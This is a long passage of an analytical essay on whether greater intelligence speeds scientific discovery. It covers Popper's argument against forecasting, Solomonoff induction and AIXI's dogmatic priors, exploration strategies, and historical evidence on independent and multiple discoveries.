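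Saffron Huang objects to *AI 2027* for a different reason. Her main concern is whether forecasting does any good, and in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she calls attempts to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". A forecast can change what it describes, which makes forecasting harder. McDonough gives the example of Marx, whose readers included capitalists who could reform their businesses and so avoid the revolution he predicted. A forecast that AI will soon do its own research might likewise attract the investment that makes it come true, or prompt laws that prevent it.

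### Häggström on the burden of proof

The mathematician Olle Häggström coined the word "vulgopopperianism" for a mistaken use of Popper's ideas. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. A vulgopopperian, as Häggström defined the term in a 2017 blog post, sees a similar asymmetry in every dispute and assumes their own view is right until the other side proves its case.

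He was writing about two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, rather than about Hall. They disagreed with him over two hypotheses:

- **H1:** superintelligence is too hard for people to achieve by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- **H2:** people could achieve it by 2100 if technological progress continues unhampered.

Häggström said that his colleagues would take H1 for granted until someone built a superintelligence, and that they dismissed all evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility". He pointed out that a vulgopopperian on the other side could just as well take H2 for granted until someone proved that an insurmountable obstacle exists. Dubhashi compared the worry about superintelligence to the fear that the CERN collider would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that this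 was very unlikely, and that nobody had made such a case for superintelligence.

Häggström's charge applies to anyone who uses Popper's argument to dismiss forecasts of superintelligence and then concludes that it isn't coming. A hypothesis isn't improbable just because nobody has proved it. "No superintelligence by 2100" is also a forecast about future knowledge, so the argument counts equally against it.

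But an equal burden of proof doesn't make the two hypotheses equally likely. Suppose superintelligence requires one missing idea, and the chance that someone will have it is the same each year. If that chance is 5%, the probability that someone will have the idea within 83 years (from 2017 to 2100) is about 99%. If it is 1%, the probability is 57%, and if it is 0.1%, only 8%. Neither Popper nor Häggström says which figure is closest. But a forecast for one particular year deserves more doubt than a forecast for the century, because even the highest of these figures gives any single year only a 5% chance.

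### From unpredictable to indeterminate

Being unable to predict what science will discover doesn't show that its course is undetermined. Critics of AI forecasts sometimes infer that it does. But a machine that prints the opposite of its own forecast can't predict its own output, even though its program determines what it will print.

Pinball is a more realistic example. According to the research group AI Impacts, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so after twelve bounces an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. No amount of intelligence can overcome this, even though the ball could follow only one path if Newton's laws held exactly. Anyone can still predict that the ball will end up at the bottom of the table.

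McDonough traces step 2 to Popper's belief that the world is indeterminate. But Popper meant his proof about predictors to cover calculating machines, which are about as deterministic as anything can be. If the proof holds for them, it holds in a world where everything is fixed in advance. Popper did argue for indeterminism in *The Open Universe*, but he distinguished the doctrine that science could in principle predict every event from the doctrine that every event is fixed. His proof counts only against the first doctrine.

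A critic who argues that scientific progress is indeterminate must also show that present conditions and the level of intelligence applied don't determine which ideas people will have, or when. Random events in the brain might make this true if they were large enough to affect what someone thinks. The critic would also have to show that the effects last. If a random event leads one chemist away from the right idea but another has it a month later, chance has made very little difference.

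Progress could also be contingent without any randomness, but whether it is contingent is a question for historians, and Popper's argument doesn't answer it.

Greater intelligence could make a discovery more likely even if no one can predict it, just as smoking makes lung cancer many times more likely even though doctors can't tell which smokers will get it. For intelligence to make no difference to the odds, every mind would have to be equally likely to come up with the missing idea, or more intelligent minds would have to overlook as many good ideas as they gain, and unpredictability is not evidence for either claim.

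## How starting assumptions limit even an ideal reasoner

A mind will miss an idea that its framework leaves out, however fast it searches. A small model illustrates how much this could matter, though nobody has measured its numbers.

Two minds search at random for the same answer, and one searches k times as fast. As with the two research groups, the faster mind wins with probability k/(k + 1), or 91% if k is 10. Now suppose that the slower mind's framework certainly contains the answer, while the faster mind's framework contains it only with probability q. The faster mind then wins with probability

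q × k/(k + 1)

If q is 0.5, a mind that is ten times faster wins only 45% of the time. Even a mind a million times faster can't win more than 50% of the time, because in half of all cases the answer is outside the area it searches.

The model is unfair to the faster mind because in it only that mind can have a blind spot. If instead each mind's framework independently has a 50% chance of containing the answer, a mind that is ten times faster finds it first about 48% of the time, the slower mind finds it first 27% of the time, and neither ever finds it in the remaining 25%. The faster mind still has the better chance, but it is far from certain to win.

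### If the faster mind can change its framework

A real mind can also notice that it is stuck and look for a new framework. Suppose one mind is a hundred times as fast as its rival but starts with the wrong framework. The rival starts with the right one and finds the answer in ten years. The faster mind would need only 0.1 years with the right framework, but if it takes 20 years to reach that framework, it finishes about ten years after its rival. If its intelligence also makes the change of framework a hundred times faster, it finds the answer in 0.3 years, long before its rival.

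The dispute is then over whether intelligence speeds up changes of framework. In this example, a modest speedup would be enough, because the faster mind would win if it changed frameworks in nine years rather than twenty.

But some changes of framework also require new observations. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when surveys showed new crust forming on the ocean floor. A smarter geologist might have accepted Wegener's evidence decades earlier, as a few did, but would still have needed ships to find out what was happening under the sea.

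### A reasoner that starts with every hypothesis

Solomonoff induction, the ideal that Yudkowsky uses in his argument about the falling apple, avoids the problem of missing frameworks by starting with every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It works like this:

1. Give each hypothesis a starting weight of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A 10-bit hypothesis starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit hypothesis with about one in a million.
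2. When new data arrives, multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that data, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Predict the next observation by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses according to their weights.

A poor prior leads this reasoner to make only a limited number of mistakes. The proof is short if the observations are a series of ones and zeros that follow a fixed rule. The probability the reasoner gives to the series so far can never fall below the weight it first gave to the true rule, because that rule predicts every observation correctly. Whenever the reasoner makes a mistake, it has given the correct observation a probability of at most 1/2, so its probability for the series falls by at least half. If the true rule started with a weight of 2^(−100), the reasoner can make at most 100 mistakes, however long the series goes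 on.

Ray Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for rules that involve chance. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the complexity of the true rule limits the total squared difference between his reasoner's predictions and those of someone who knows the true probabilities.

The choice of programming language affects the limit but doesn't remove it. If the shortest program for the true rule is 300 bits longer in another language, the reasoner may make 300 more mistakes before it learns the rule. Giving the true rule a starting weight of zero would be much worse, because no evidence could raise it. Deutsch's machine that couldn't consider uranium had in effect given it a weight of zero.

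The theorem supports the view that enough intelligence can overcome bad assumptions, but it limits only the number of mistakes, not the time it takes to make them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes learning as fast in practice if the sequence is not too complex. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) adds that the limit doesn't indicate when the mistakes will occur. If only one observation in a million distinguishes Einstein's theory from Newton's, the reasoner could predict almost everything correctly for centuries while giving most of its weight to the wrong theory.

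### What happens when the reasoner is only nearly ideal

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because no program can work out K for every hypothesis. Real systems can at best approximate it, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that a close approximation can be far worse at overcoming a bad prior. If w is the weight that the prior gives to the truth, the ideal reasoner's total error is at most about log(1/w). For an approximate reasoner, the limit is about

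log(1/w) + η/w

where η measures, in bits, how far the approximation falls short of the ideal on average. Suppose w is one in a billion and η is a hundredth of a bit. The first term is then about 30, and the second is ten million.

An approximate reasoner might guess at random after a series of observations that the ideal reasoner considers almost impossible. Such a series rarely comes up in training, so the guessing barely affects the reasoner's average score. But in a world where the series does come up, the approximate reasoner may keep guessing long after the ideal one would have learned the rule behind the observations.

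The extra error is less than η when averaged over all possible worlds, with each world weighted by its prior probability. An AI could therefore do very well on almost every problem and still fail badly when the truth is something its training made it treat as very unlikely. Li and Teng think this may help explain why language models can score highly on benchmarks and still fail on rare kinds of problem.

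Li and Teng's formula describes the worst case, though, and doesn't show that any existing model is this bad. The result is new, and they used AI tools to draft the proofs, which they say they checked. They also show that giving a neglected kind of problem a larger share of the training improves a system's guarantee on it. This should help when developers know what they have neglected, but they can't easily include examples of a discovery that nobody expects.

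### Why acting is harder than predicting

Solomonoff's reasoner only observes, whereas researchers have to choose what to observe. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. AIXI starts with the same kind of prior and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it avoids. Similarly, someone who always orders the soup at a restaurant never learns what the fish is like. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly AIXI can perform as a result.

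"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" shows how to build a "dogmatic prior" around any habit that a computer program could follow, such as always growing a bacterium at 37°C. The prior might give about 99% of its weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally until the agent first breaks the habit, after which its reward is zero forever. The other 1% goes to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally whatever the agent does.

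As long as the agent keeps to its habit, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so their weights never change. Suppose the habit earns a reward of 0.3 out of a possible 1, and trying another temperature would actually earn 1. The agent expects 0.3 if it keeps to the habit, but only 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 if it tries another temperature, so it never does. Thinking harder wouldn't help, because it has already calculated everything perfectly.

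In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a point for each digit it predicts correctly in a series of ones and zeros. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a method that is right only a third of the time, while someone tossing a coin would be right half the time. Here a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power loses to a coin. (If AIXI cared only about the very next point, it would do well, because the threat of future disaster wouldn't matter to it.)

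Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can't settle whether an agent with such a silly prior is intelligent, because the measure also depends on the choice of programming language. Leike and Hutter prove that a version of AIXI with a bad prior can score close to the lowest possible intelligence when the measure uses a different language. In some languages, doing nothing scores close to the highest. A defender of the guarantee might reply that intelligence must include a suitable prior. That makes the guarantee easier to defend, but a mind then needs more than excellent reasoning to count as intelligent, and Benthall would say that it also needs luck.

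Bad priors can also limit an agent without involving threats. Leike and Hutter describe an agent with a limited lifetime that believes coin tosses will scramble its actions and that nothing it does will make any difference. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, from doing anything.

### Whether such priors are too contrived to matter

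Leike and Hutter themselves call the programming languages behind these priors unnatural. Nobody has an obvious reason to build a machine that is 99% sure that changing an incubator's temperature would lead to permanent disaster.

It is also hard to say what makes a language natural. One suggested test is that short translators must exist in both directions between the language and a standard one, but the language behind the 99% prior can pass it. That language needs at most seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. Translating the other way takes roughly as many bits as describing the habit, plus a fixed amount, and a simple habit has a short description. The test also leaves open which language should be the standard.

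People have sometimes held milder versions of a dogmatic prior. According to the chronicler Gomes Eanes de Zurara, Portuguese sailors in the early fifteenth century believed that no ship could return from beyond Cape Bojador, in north-west Africa. Every crew turned back before the cape, so none found evidence against the belief. Prince Henry sent ships for twelve years without success. One of his captains, Gil Eanes, turned back on his first attempt, but Henry sent him again, and in 1434 Eanes sailed past the cape and came home safely.

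### Making the agent explore

The usual remedy for a dogmatic prior is similar to Henry's and makes the agent try things it expects to go badly. One method is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again.

With the dogmatic prior above, the agent would pick the harmless hypothesis about once in every hundred draws, so it would have a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 460. It would then try another temperature, see that no disaster followed, and rule out the other hypothesis for good.

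In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that the expected performance of an agent using Thompson sampling gets closer and closer to the best it could achieve from its current position, in any environment to which it gives some weight at the start. But the proof doesn't limit how long this takes, so an agent that is certain to learn eventually can still lose to a rival that learns sooner. They think a general limit on the time is probably impossible.

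An agent judged only "from its current position" counts as performing perfectly even after it falls into a trap with no way out, because nothing it does could improve its situation. Leike and colleagues can put a limit on the total reward the agent loses only if it can recover from its mistakes.

Whether an intelligent agent makes a discovery also depends partly on what it wants, because exploring isn't always worthwhile. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a known drug cures 95% of patients. Among a thousand untested compounds, one cures everybody and the rest do nothing. An agent that cares mainly about the near future will keep using the known drug forever, while an agent that uses Thompson sampling will try about 500 compounds on average before it finds the perfect one. The first agent has a sensible prior and calculates correctly, but it never finds the perfect drug because it values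 later cures too little to accept the failures during the search.

Occasional random exploration isn't always enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that an agent that explores less and less often may miss events that become rare even faster. Other agents, such as Inq, explore when they expect to learn a lot. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq's performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, provided it plans only a limited distance ahead.

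But such thorough exploration is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove that, assuming the environment doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, an agent with this kind of guarantee will eventually be destroyed, or so incapacitated that it couldn't even destroy itself. The agent can never be sure that something it has been avoiding hasn't become worthwhile, so it has to keep trying everything. If this gave it a 1% chance of a fatal accident each year, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century and a 0.004% chance of surviving a millennium. Cohen and colleagues suggest a safer agent that leaves the exploring to a mentor, but they guarantee only that it will eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

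The agent in these theorems has to succeed in every environment that a computer could simulate, including absurd ones, while a research group only has to succeed in ours. Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which an agent can always get back to any earlier situation. In such environments, an ideal Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead will learn to act optimally without being forced to explore. Much laboratory work is close to this, since researchers can throw away a failed culture and grow another. A bad prior should do the most lasting damage where mistakes are expensive or permanent, because a cautious agent has the most reason not to test its fears there.

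Nobody can build AIXI, because it isn't computable. Solomonoff induction isn't computable either, so this objection applies equally to the favorable results about it. Leike and Hutter say that dogmatic priors are a problem for Bayesian agents in general, including ones much simpler than AIXI.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

The "no free lunch" theorems, which critics sometimes cite as proof that no general-purpose intelligence can outperform any other, rest on an assumption that makes learning impossible. In one version, a learner sees the correct yes-or-no labels for some objects and has to guess the rest. If every possible set of labels is equally likely, all learners will average 50%, because the labels a learner has seen give it no information about the others. As Lattimore and Hutter note, a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a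 blue one. Almost all random data is patternless, and no method can compress more than about one random string in 500,000 by even 20 bits. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that real data is very different. They could compress the labels in most of the datasets they tried, and networks designed for images also learned from tables of data on subjects such as flight delays. Even untrained language models assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than to complex ones.

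In another version of the theorem, every learner will probably do badly on some problem that another learner would solve perfectly. This rules out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, but it doesn't show that science contains any problems on which a very intelligent learner would do worse than another. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that no set of starting assumptions works well in every situation, although a learning method can still be justified relative to its assumptions.

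### Miller on where hypotheses come from

Solomonoff's reasoner has all its hypotheses before it sees any data, but people have to think of theirs. In *Machine Guessing*, the philosopher David Miller agrees with Popper and Deutsch that nobody can derive hypotheses from experience.

Suppose a child eats a red berry one morning and feels ill. She might conclude that red berries are poisonous, that all berries are poisonous, or that she shouldn't eat before noon. Her experience fits all three, so she can't tell from it which one to believe. On Miller's view, she has to guess what kind of thing made her ill.

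Miller argues that even if a machine follows a rule for producing hypotheses, somebody must have guessed that the rule would suit the problem. He quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who thought discovery must always depend on "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin".

A machine can list every program mechanically, so Solomonoff's reasoner doesn't need inspiration to come up with hypotheses. But there are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to get through them. Any real mind can consider only a tiny part of the list, so it needs some way to choose which part, and Miller would call that choice a guess.

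Miller is right that no rule for choosing hypotheses is guaranteed to work, but some guessed rules work far better than others. A doctor who first considers the common causes of a cough will usually find the right one sooner than a doctor who works through a medical dictionary from A to Z, even though neither can prove that her method will work for the next patient. Miller's argument, like Deutsch's, leaves open whether a more intelligent mind would have better rules.

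Miller calls learning machines an impressive feat of engineering that has no bearing on scientific method. He means that they don't solve the problem of how to justify a general law from particular cases. We can set that problem aside if we only want to predict how soon a machine will find an answer, and instead count how often its guesses succeed. But its past success rate is most reliable as a guide to new problems that resemble the old ones, and a problem that requires a new framework may not resemble any of them.

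## What independent discovery says about inevitability

When two people independently make the same discovery, neither of them seems to have been necessary for it. Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, only hours before his rival Elisha Gray got to the patent office. If Bell had never been born, we would presumably have had Gray's telephone instead. If most discoveries are like this, the loss of any one discoverer would cause only a short delay, because somebody else is close to the same idea.

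The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made this argument famous in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), which listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, no matter who makes it, although nobody can predict what it will be.

In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1961) argued that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", which more than one person makes independently, and that "singletons", which only one person makes, are the ones that need a special explanation. Scientists who learn that someone has beaten them often drop the work, so a discovery that several people were about to make can be credited to one. Merton found that even great scientists often made the same discoveries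 as others, with Lord Kelvin involved in at least 32 multiples.

Kevin Kelly doubts that intelligence alone can solve problems, but he is more confident that inventions are inevitable. Kelly (2010) suggests that if technology converges as evolution sometimes does, a rerun of history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order. In that case, the two groups studying the bacterium would be heading for the same results, and greater intelligence would change only when they reached them.

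### Why a list of cases gives no rate

A list of 148 cases shows that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. Any large city has more than 148 pairs of twins, though most of its people aren't twins. To estimate the rate, researchers have to choose a set of discoveries without regard to whether they were multiple, and then count how many had more than one discoverer.

The length of the list also depends on how loosely one describes an invention. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* quotes Ogburn and Thomas's entry for the steamboat, which lists Fulton, Jouffroy, Rumsey, Stevens and Symington. But Jouffroy's boat ran in 1783 and Fulton's in 1807, and Rumsey drove his with a jet of water instead of paddle wheels. Five people invented the steamboat if the term covers any boat with a steam engine, but perhaps only one did if it means a particular design that works well enough to carry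 paying passengers.

Multiples would turn up even if discovery were mostly luck. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one apple, at random, on a tree with a thousand apples. On average, each apple attracts one hand. The chance that an apple attracts exactly n hands is then about e^(−1)/n!, which gives:

| Hands on the apple | Share of apples |
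| --- | --- |
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two or more | 26% |

Suppose 1,000 people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, where each apple stands for a possible discovery. About 370 apples will go untouched, and about four in ten of the others will be chosen by more than one person. Historians see only the discoveries that somebody made, so they can't conclude from frequent independent discovery that discoveries are inevitable.

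The apple-picking model is crude because it ignores that people can later make discoveries they missed, and that some discoveries are much easier than others. Other chance models fit the same counts of multiple discoveries but imply different numbers of missed ones, so we can't work out from those counts how many discoveries everybody has missed.

Merton knew that part of the evidence was missing, and wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that inevitability holds only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". We usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem within ten years. There's an 83% chance that at least one will solve it and a 47% chance that two or more will, which would make the solution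 look inevitable. If a funder closes four of the laboratories to avoid duplication, the chance of a solution falls to 30%.

### How often researchers duplicate each other

Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that try to measure a rate. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Of these, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%. The two answers are fairly consistent, because a scientist who has completed forty projects at that risk has a 64% chance of having been beaten to a result at least once.

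The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They normally submit each structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. The records therefore include teams that lost the race, which let the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein see when two teams had independently worked on the same protein. This happened with 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

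But everyone in the field knows that a protein has a shape and roughly how to find it, so the figure measures how often two teams choose the same question. Deutsch is more concerned with questions that nobody has thought to ask, and the data bank has no record of those.

For a closer measure of new ideas, Painter and colleagues searched papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical words that were new to the field. Such a word usually meant that someone had borrowed a concept from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) had entered through more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks the true rate of independent introduction is nearer 2–3%.

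Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013, if two inventors applied for a US patent on the same invention, the patent office could hold an "interference" to decide who had invented it first. There were 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period. This figure probably misses a lot of duplication, because an inventor who had clearly come second had little reason to fight an expensive case.

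Clancy also estimates how often someone reinvents a patented invention. Examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of patents when rejecting later applications as not new. At most 57% of such rejections seem to have ended the application, so perhaps 8% of inventions are reinvented within ten years. Clancy doesn't put much weight on this figure, because some of the later applicants may have been copying, and other people who could have reinvented something will have found that it already existed and stopped.

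### If the discoverer gives up

These rates describe people who make a discovery at nearly the same time. For inevitability, we need to know whether anyone would have made it eventually if the first person hadn't. Clancy gets a rough answer by assuming that a project takes a year and that the chance of someone else publishing the idea is the same every year. If that chance is p, then

probability that the idea is still unfound after 20 years = (1 − p)^20

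If a scientist abandons a typical idea, probably no one else will have discovered it 20 years later. The probability is 67% if the chance of someone else discovering it is 2% a year, and 54% if it is 3% a year. If the 2–3% chance covers a two-year project instead of a single year, the range rises to 74–82%.

The calculation assumes that the chance of discovery is constant, but that chance may rise as researchers fill in the knowledge around a gap, or fall if the field moves on and stops looking. It also leaves out people who avoid a problem because they know somebody good is working on it. If that person gave up, some of them might take over.

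Differences in how likely each idea is to be found matter even more. An average of 2% could mean that one idea in ten has a 20% chance of being found each year and the other nine have none. After twenty years, 90% of ideas would still be unfound, compared with 67% if every idea had a 2% chance, but nearly all the ideas that could be found would have been.

### Why famous inventions have so many inventors

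The rate is much higher for major inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) selected about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He looked for other people who had independently described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded or come close. He found at least one such effort for 105 of the inventions (55%). For 72 inventions (38% of the total), more than one person succeeded or came close.

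In one of these cases, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. In another, people in England and Scotland had made more than thirty attempts to build a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick first ran his in 1831. Potter tried to leave out copies, such as the vulcanised rubber of Thomas Hancock, who had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's. He admits he often had to judge who knew what.

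Potter thinks his rates are so much higher than Clancy's mainly because important problems attract more people. Evidence from structural biology supports this. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would bring, using only information available before work began. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted many more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.

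Potter also counted duplicates that were decades apart, whereas Hill and Stein's had to overlap in time. He counts the electric telegraph as a multiple partly because Francisco Salvá Campillo proposed one in 1804, 28 years before Samuel Morse began work on his. An idea with a 2.5% chance of occurring to someone in any one year has a 40% chance of occurring to someone over twenty years, so the two sets of figures are closer than they look.

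The way the inventions were selected probably raises Potter's rates too. Historians and patent lawyers have searched hard for earlier versions of the light bulb, but nobody has done the same for an obscure improvement to a valve. A list of historic inventions also leaves out any that people could have made but didn't.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025) claim more boldly in *Is Science Inevitable?* that scientific breakthroughs are normally made independently more than once and are therefore inevitable. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier paper, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as independent versions of the same discovery, but two papers can replace the same predecessor with different ideas. One of their examples is the structure of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin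 and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953, but Watson and Crick had relied on Franklin's X-ray results.

More usefully, they found that a few discoveries have a great many discoverers while most have few, which doesn't fit Price's model, where every discovery is equally easy to make. Clancy likewise concludes that someone else is fairly likely to find the central ideas of science, but not the minor ones. If the annual chance of someone else finding an important idea is 10% instead of 2–3%, the chance that nobody else finds it within twenty years drops to 12%.

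Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance nobody sees until later, because few people are looking for them. Potter replies that his list includes some of these, such as electromagnetic induction, and still has a high rate of multiples. He calls this weak evidence, since he didn't separate the inventions that looked important beforehand from those that didn't. Such ideas may also reach the list only if somebody found them, which would be more likely if more people were looking.

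### When scientists can't read each other's work

A better test would be to run history twice. Wars have come closest to doing this, by cutting scientists off from each other.

The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. They measured how similar the titles of scientific papers were across countries. Before 1914, the title of an American paper was about as similar to its closest matches from Germany and its allies as to its closest matches from the United States. In every year of the war, the similarity to the German side fell relative to the similarity to other American papers. The decline stopped when the journals began to circulate again, but the similarity didn't fully recover.

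So the two sides' research topics diverged in only four years. But this is weaker evidence for contingency than it sounds, because governments at war wanted different things from their scientists, and a title shows what somebody worked on, not what they found. If German chemists study explosives while American chemists study dyes, they may still discover the same chemistry in a different order.

The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe how, during the Cold War, Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up areas of mathematics in Moscow that received far less attention in the United States. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know about it. After the Soviet Union opened up, he took the problem to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal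 of work on such problems. American mathematicians also began citing Soviet papers much more often.

This evidence is still only anecdotes and citation counts. As a sharper test, Clancy suggests counting how many of the hundred most cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West had a Western equivalent. He also points out that Soviet mathematics didn't obviously transform American mathematics when it arrived, perhaps because each side had already found the most important results independently.

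The longest separation was between the Americas and the rest of the world. People on both sides independently developed farming, writing and calendars. Potters in ancient Mexico made small animal figures that rolled on wheels, but no society in the Americas is known to have used wheels for transport before Columbus. The usual explanation is that the Americas had no horses or oxen to pull carts, though this explains the lack of carts better than the lack of wheelbarrows, which people can push themselves.

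Unpublished work can test whether a single discovery was inevitable. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about Merton, mentions Henry Cavendish, many of whose results remained unknown in his notebooks after his death while others made the same discoveries. In 1781, he found that an electric current is proportional to the voltage. Georg Ohm published the same law in 1827, so Cavendish's failure to publish didn't prevent the law from becoming known, but it may have delayed it by up to 46 years.

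### Inventions that could have come sooner

Some inventions seem to have appeared centuries after people had everything they needed to make them, which is evidence against the idea that an invention appears as soon as its preconditions are in place. The hot-air balloon is one example. Another is the flying shuttle, which lets a weaver send the thread across a loom by tugging a cord. John Kay patented it in 1733, thousands of years after people began weaving, and it needed little more than wood and string. A third is the stethoscope, which René Laennec first made in 1816 by rolling up some paper.

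The maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser, is a more useful case because it depended on modern physics. In 1917 Einstein described the effect behind it, in which radiation makes an excited atom or molecule give off more radiation of the same kind. By 1934 physicists had measured how ammonia gas absorbs microwaves. Charles Townes and his students at Columbia University got the first maser working in 1954, using ammonia. While they were building it, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, two of the most distinguished physicists in the department, told Townes that it wouldn't work and that he was wasting money.

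How late the maser was depends on whether it needed the microwave equipment that radar research had greatly improved during the Second World War. If it did, the maser came about eight years later than it could have. If the equipment of 1934 would have been enough, it came twenty years late.

But Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov independently developed the idea of the maser in Moscow at about the same time as Townes, and the three shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics. Two groups can therefore have an idea almost simultaneously even though it may have been possible years earlier. This fits much better with the view that the maser was bound to be invented eventually than with the view that it was invented as soon as it could be.

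Lists of late inventions have the same weakness as Ogburn and Thomas's list, because nobody knows what share of inventions were late. Hindsight also makes an invention look easier than it was. A medieval weaver who thought of the flying shuttle might have had no use for faster weaving if yarn was scarce.

### Whether shared knowledge explains the coincidences

In *Multiple discoveries, inevitability, and scientific realism* (2021), the philosophers Luca Tambolo and Gustavo Cevolani accept that researchers often make the same discovery independently, but deny that this supports the view that science had to turn out as it did. Researchers who arrive at the same result usually start with much the same background knowledge, so their agreement may be better evidence of that shared background than of where any successful science would have ended up.

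Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently came up with evolution by natural selection, but both were English naturalists who had collected specimens in the tropics, and both said that reading Malthus on population had helped give them the idea. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the several people who discovered the conservation of energy in the nineteenth century also shared influences. Many were German speakers, who lived where a philosophy of the unity of nature was popular, and many people at the time were thinking about engines. Amy Ione's encyclopedia article *Multiple Discovery* (1999) explains the concept as a way of showing that scientists work in a community and learn from a constant exchange of ideas, which makes their discoveries only relatively independent.

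When several people make the same discovery independently, that is evidence that the result was likely given what people already knew. To show that it was inevitable, one would also have to show that people were bound to acquire that knowledge. If a theory had a 90% chance of appearing by 1950 once physicists had quantum mechanics, but quantum mechanics had only a 50% chance of arriving in time, the theory had a 45% chance of appearing by this route.

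A believer in inevitability can answer that the background consists of earlier discoveries, many of which were also made independently by more than one person. This strengthens the case, but small doubts add up over a long chain of discoveries. If each of twenty steps has a 90% chance of happening on time when the previous one did, the chance that all twenty happen on time is 12%. But a delayed step can still happen, and later researchers may find a way around it. Philosophers still dispute how far a different background could have led to a different but equally successful science.

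Using different methods can make two discoveries more independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) describes a case from November 1974, when teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle on the same day. Richter's team collided electrons with positrons in California, while Ting's fired protons at a beryllium target in New York. Such different experiments are very unlikely to produce the same false result, so their agreement is strong evidence that the particle exists, though not that every civilisation would build accelerators.

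The objection matters less for the two groups studying the bacterium, because they start with the same literature. Multiples are evidence about how likely the explanation is given that literature, which is the likelihood that matters for these groups. The objection matters much more for forecasts that run for centuries, in which a superintelligence would be building on its own discoveries.

### More attempts, or the same attempt repeated

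Merton thought his evidence was compatible with the existence of genius. He argued that if a genius had never lived, other people would have made the same discoveries, but it would have taken a considerable number of them. On this view, one much smarter mind can do the work of many ordinary researchers.

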